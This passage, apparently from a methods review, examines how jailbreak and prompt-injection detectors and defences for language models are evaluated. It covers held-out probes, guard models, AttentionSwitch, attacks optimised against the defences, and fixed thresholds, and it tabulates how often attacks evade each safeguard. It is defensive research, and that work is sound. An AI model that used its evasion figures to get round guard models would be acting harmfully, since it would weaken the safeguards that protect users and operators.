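Datasets with the same label can differ greatly in difficulty. With each dataset held out in turn, the probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench requests but 42.8% of HarmBench requests. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs, it detected 98.9% of the injections using activations from Llama-3.1-8B and none using activations from Qwen-3.5-2B. An average over "unseen injections" would therefore depend heavily on which dataset and language model the evaluator chose.

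Fomin also compared the probe with released guard models, whose thresholds determine how many harmless prompts they wrongly flag (the false-positive rate). Fomin set the probe's threshold to give the same rate as each guard model:

| Guard model | False positives (%) | Type of attack | Guard model detects (%) | Held-out probe detects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4 | password extraction | 100.0 | 11.5 |
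| Llama Guard | 3.0 | plain harmful requests | 97.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama Guard | 3.0 | hidden injections | 27.4 | 60.4 |

The probe was not trained on the dataset, but the guard models may have been. The comparison can still help a buyer choose between finished products, but it doesn't show whether reading activations is a better method than reading text, because the difference in results may come from training data.

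Fomin acknowledges that leave-one-dataset-out testing, which uses fixed prompts, does not measure robustness to an attacker who adapts.

### Training on plain requests alone

Obidov and colleagues hold out attacks instead of datasets, and their results look much better. Their defence, AttentionSwitch, leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. It learns to strengthen or weaken the outputs of 20% of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text.

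The low-data version of AttentionSwitch trains on 15 harmless examples and 15 harmful ones: five plain harmful requests, five human-written jailbreaks and five GCG attacks. Obidov and colleagues test it on 235 new prompts from each of nine families, the three used in training and six others. They also train versions whose 15 harmful examples all come from one family. The table averages results over five language models. Its first row is calculated from the results for each model.

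| Harmful examples in training | Attacks rejected, nine families (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) | Harmless but alarming prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no added defence | 71.2 | 99.1 | 8.6 |
| plain harmful requests | 96.44 | 98.52 | 10.32 |
| human-written jailbreaks | 98.32 | 97.00 | 11.12 |
| GCG | 97.18 | 97.96 | 11.44 |
| all three | 96.58 | 97.68 | 10.08 |

A plain harmful request contains nothing adversarial, so its role is much like that of the unaltered image in a test of image classifiers. Training on plain requests alone covers one of the nine families (11%), and training on all three families covers a third. The scores nevertheless differ by only 0.14 points, which is too small to interpret, since retraining the three-family version with three other random seeds gave an average of 96.74%. Tripling the coverage with the same number of examples apparently did not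 improve the score.

The held-out families were about as easy to reject as the training families, which makes the high scores weaker evidence of general robustness. Splitting the published results by family shows that, without the defence, the models rejected 72.4% of attacks from the three training families and 70.6% from the other six. Training on the three families raised these figures to 95.3% and 97.2%, so the defence did slightly better on the attacks it had not trained on. Its lowest rejection rate was for human-written jailbreaks, which were in its training data.

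Most of the held-out families are also similar. Five of the six search automatically for a string of text to combine with the request, as GCG does, and one of these is an extension of GCG. The exception is PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The undefended models rejected 48.9% of PAIR prompts on average, and the version trained only on plain requests rejected 93.8%. This 45-point gain is the study's best evidence that robustness carries over to new attacks, because that version was not trained on rewritten requests or any other kind of jailbreak.

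However, the harmful requests used for training and testing come from the same four collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones apparently all come from a fifth. Obidov and colleagues therefore hold out attacks but not datasets, the reverse of Fomin's main test. Some of the gain could come from recognising the style of those collections. Refusals rose only from 8.6% to about 10% on a separate collection of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as questions about shooting a goal in football, which is evidence against a crude shortcut of this kind. A test on harmful requests from a new collection would be more informative.

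The main test also uses prompts that were apparently prepared against the undefended models. Obidov and colleagues ran a further test in which they optimised GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models, which makes the attacks adaptive. The defence had trained only on plain requests, so both families were also unseen. These averages are calculated from the results for the five models:

| Attack | No added defence (%) | Defended, prepared prompts (%) | Defended, attack optimised against the defence (%) |
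|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 95.6 | 88.9 |
| PAIR | 48.9 | 93.8 | 81.5 |

The rejection rates in the last column average 85.2%, so attacks get through more than twice as often as with prepared prompts. The lowest rate was 71.5%, for GCG against DeepSeek-7B. The defended models were still clearly more robust than the undefended ones, and AttentionSwitch did better than the two other targeted defences in the same test. The 85.2% average is a better estimate than 96.44% of how well AttentionSwitch would do against an attacker who can study it, though neither figure covers attacks of a completely different kind.

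Rejection rates should also be read alongside the other two columns of the training table. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 examples rejected 96.1% of attacks but answered only 24.6% of harmless prompts. A model that refuses everything would reject 100% of attacks, much as the classifier that always answers "cat" scores best on worst-case CR.

### Fixed thresholds and new attacks

A detector that generally scores attacks above harmless prompts may still miss most attacks, because someone has to choose its threshold before the new attacks arrive. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this with three released guard models and a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, used as a judge. For each model, Biswas set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard injection dataset, and kept that threshold for every other test. The table gives the percentage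 of attacks missed.

| Attacks | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct injections (same dataset as the threshold) | 54.8 | 53.2 | 83.7 | 31.2 |
| harmful content hidden in documents | 65.0 | 21.7 | 90.0 | 46.7 |
| instructions in documents that change the task | 69.3 | 69.3 | 96.7 | 80.5 |
| jailbreaks | 13.6 | 1.0 | 8.3 | 8.1 |

All four detectors do best on jailbreaks, even though jailbreaks are nominally a shift away from the dataset used to set the threshold. According to Biswas, the guard models do best on them because jailbreaks resemble the models' training data. A test can therefore differ from the data used to set the threshold and still resemble the data used to train the model, so an evaluator should describe the two datasets separately.

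A detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks. On instructions that change the task, the judge's AUC was 0.909, close to what Fomin's Llama-3.1-8B probe reached on held-out datasets, but it missed 80.5% of the attacks. It wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks within the intended 1% false-positive rate. ProtectAI-v2's problem goes beyond its threshold, because its AUC on the same test was 0.424, which is worse than guessing. It flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents and still missed 69.3% of the attacks.

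Biswas also measured how confident the guard models were when they missed an attack, by averaging 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the score. The average was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. These high values are mostly due to the thresholds, which lie between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so the average can't fall below 0.972 for any of these guard models. The results still show that a very low score doesn't prove an input is safe, but not that confidence stays constant as attacks change.

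A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the inputs it scores at 0.2 are attacks. On harmful content in documents, the larger Prompt Guard had a calibration error of 0.062 over all inputs and 0.907 over the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks. A detector that gave every input a score of 60/838, about 0.07, would be perfectly calibrated but have an error of 0.93 on the attacks alone. The 0.907 therefore reflects low scores for attacks more than faulty calibration. Biswas's practical conclusion still holds, because when attacks are rare, a small overall error is not evidence that a guard model catches them.

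### Low false-positive rates and real traffic

Most prompts in real use are harmless, so operators can tolerate few false positives. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several detectors on 694 prompts and measured detection at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. One of them, based on the language model DeBERTa, did as follows on new prompts from the training datasets and on a mixture of HarmBench attacks and harmless instructions from another dataset:

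| Measure | Same datasets as training | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.986 | 0.854 |
| attacks detected at 5% false positives | 94.5% | 52.2% |
| attacks detected at 1% false positives | 74.4% | 33.7% |

AUC falls by 13 points, and the detection rate at 1% false positives falls by 41 points. The 74.4% is imprecise because the first test has only 40 harmless prompts. A single false positive would mean a false-positive rate of 2.5%, so 74.4% is the detection rate with no false positives. Akinrele and Gowda also calculated these detection rates from each test set's own results, which in effect sets a new threshold for each one. An operator who had to keep an old threshold, as in Biswas's test, could get worse results.

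The best detector changed with the test. By macro-F1, which balances errors on attacks against errors on harmless prompts, DeBERTa did best on the new datasets in the table. On a second test, whose harmless prompts contained typical attack wording, a simple model based on word frequencies did best. On a third, a hybrid of two methods did best. ProtectAI-v2, the guard model that Biswas also tested, detected no attacks on the second test at a 1% false-positive rate. On the third test, it detected more attacks at that rate than the detectors Akinrele and Gowda compared it with. Ranking detectors on a single held-out dataset would therefore be as unreliable as ranking image defences on a single held-out attack family.

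Harmless prompts can also change after an evaluator sets the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then tested the detectors on prompts from real chatbot users. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples, wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the users' prompts, depending on the language model. The game's knowledge set contains only attacks, so it doesn't capture which harmless prompts were used to set the threshold.

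Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the false-positive rate closer to its target, but it also showed that the detectors missed most attacks in some attack families, including some with a high AUC. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the detection rate for each family at a stated false-positive rate, measured on traffic like that in deployment.

Tehabsim and colleagues also tested adding information about a held-out family to a detector without further training the language model. MTK stores 800 harmless and 800 harmful examples. They replaced some of the harmful ones with prompts resembling one of the jailbreak families, kept the total the same, and reset the threshold. Changing the stored examples substantially altered which families the detectors caught, and improving detection of one family could reduce detection of others.
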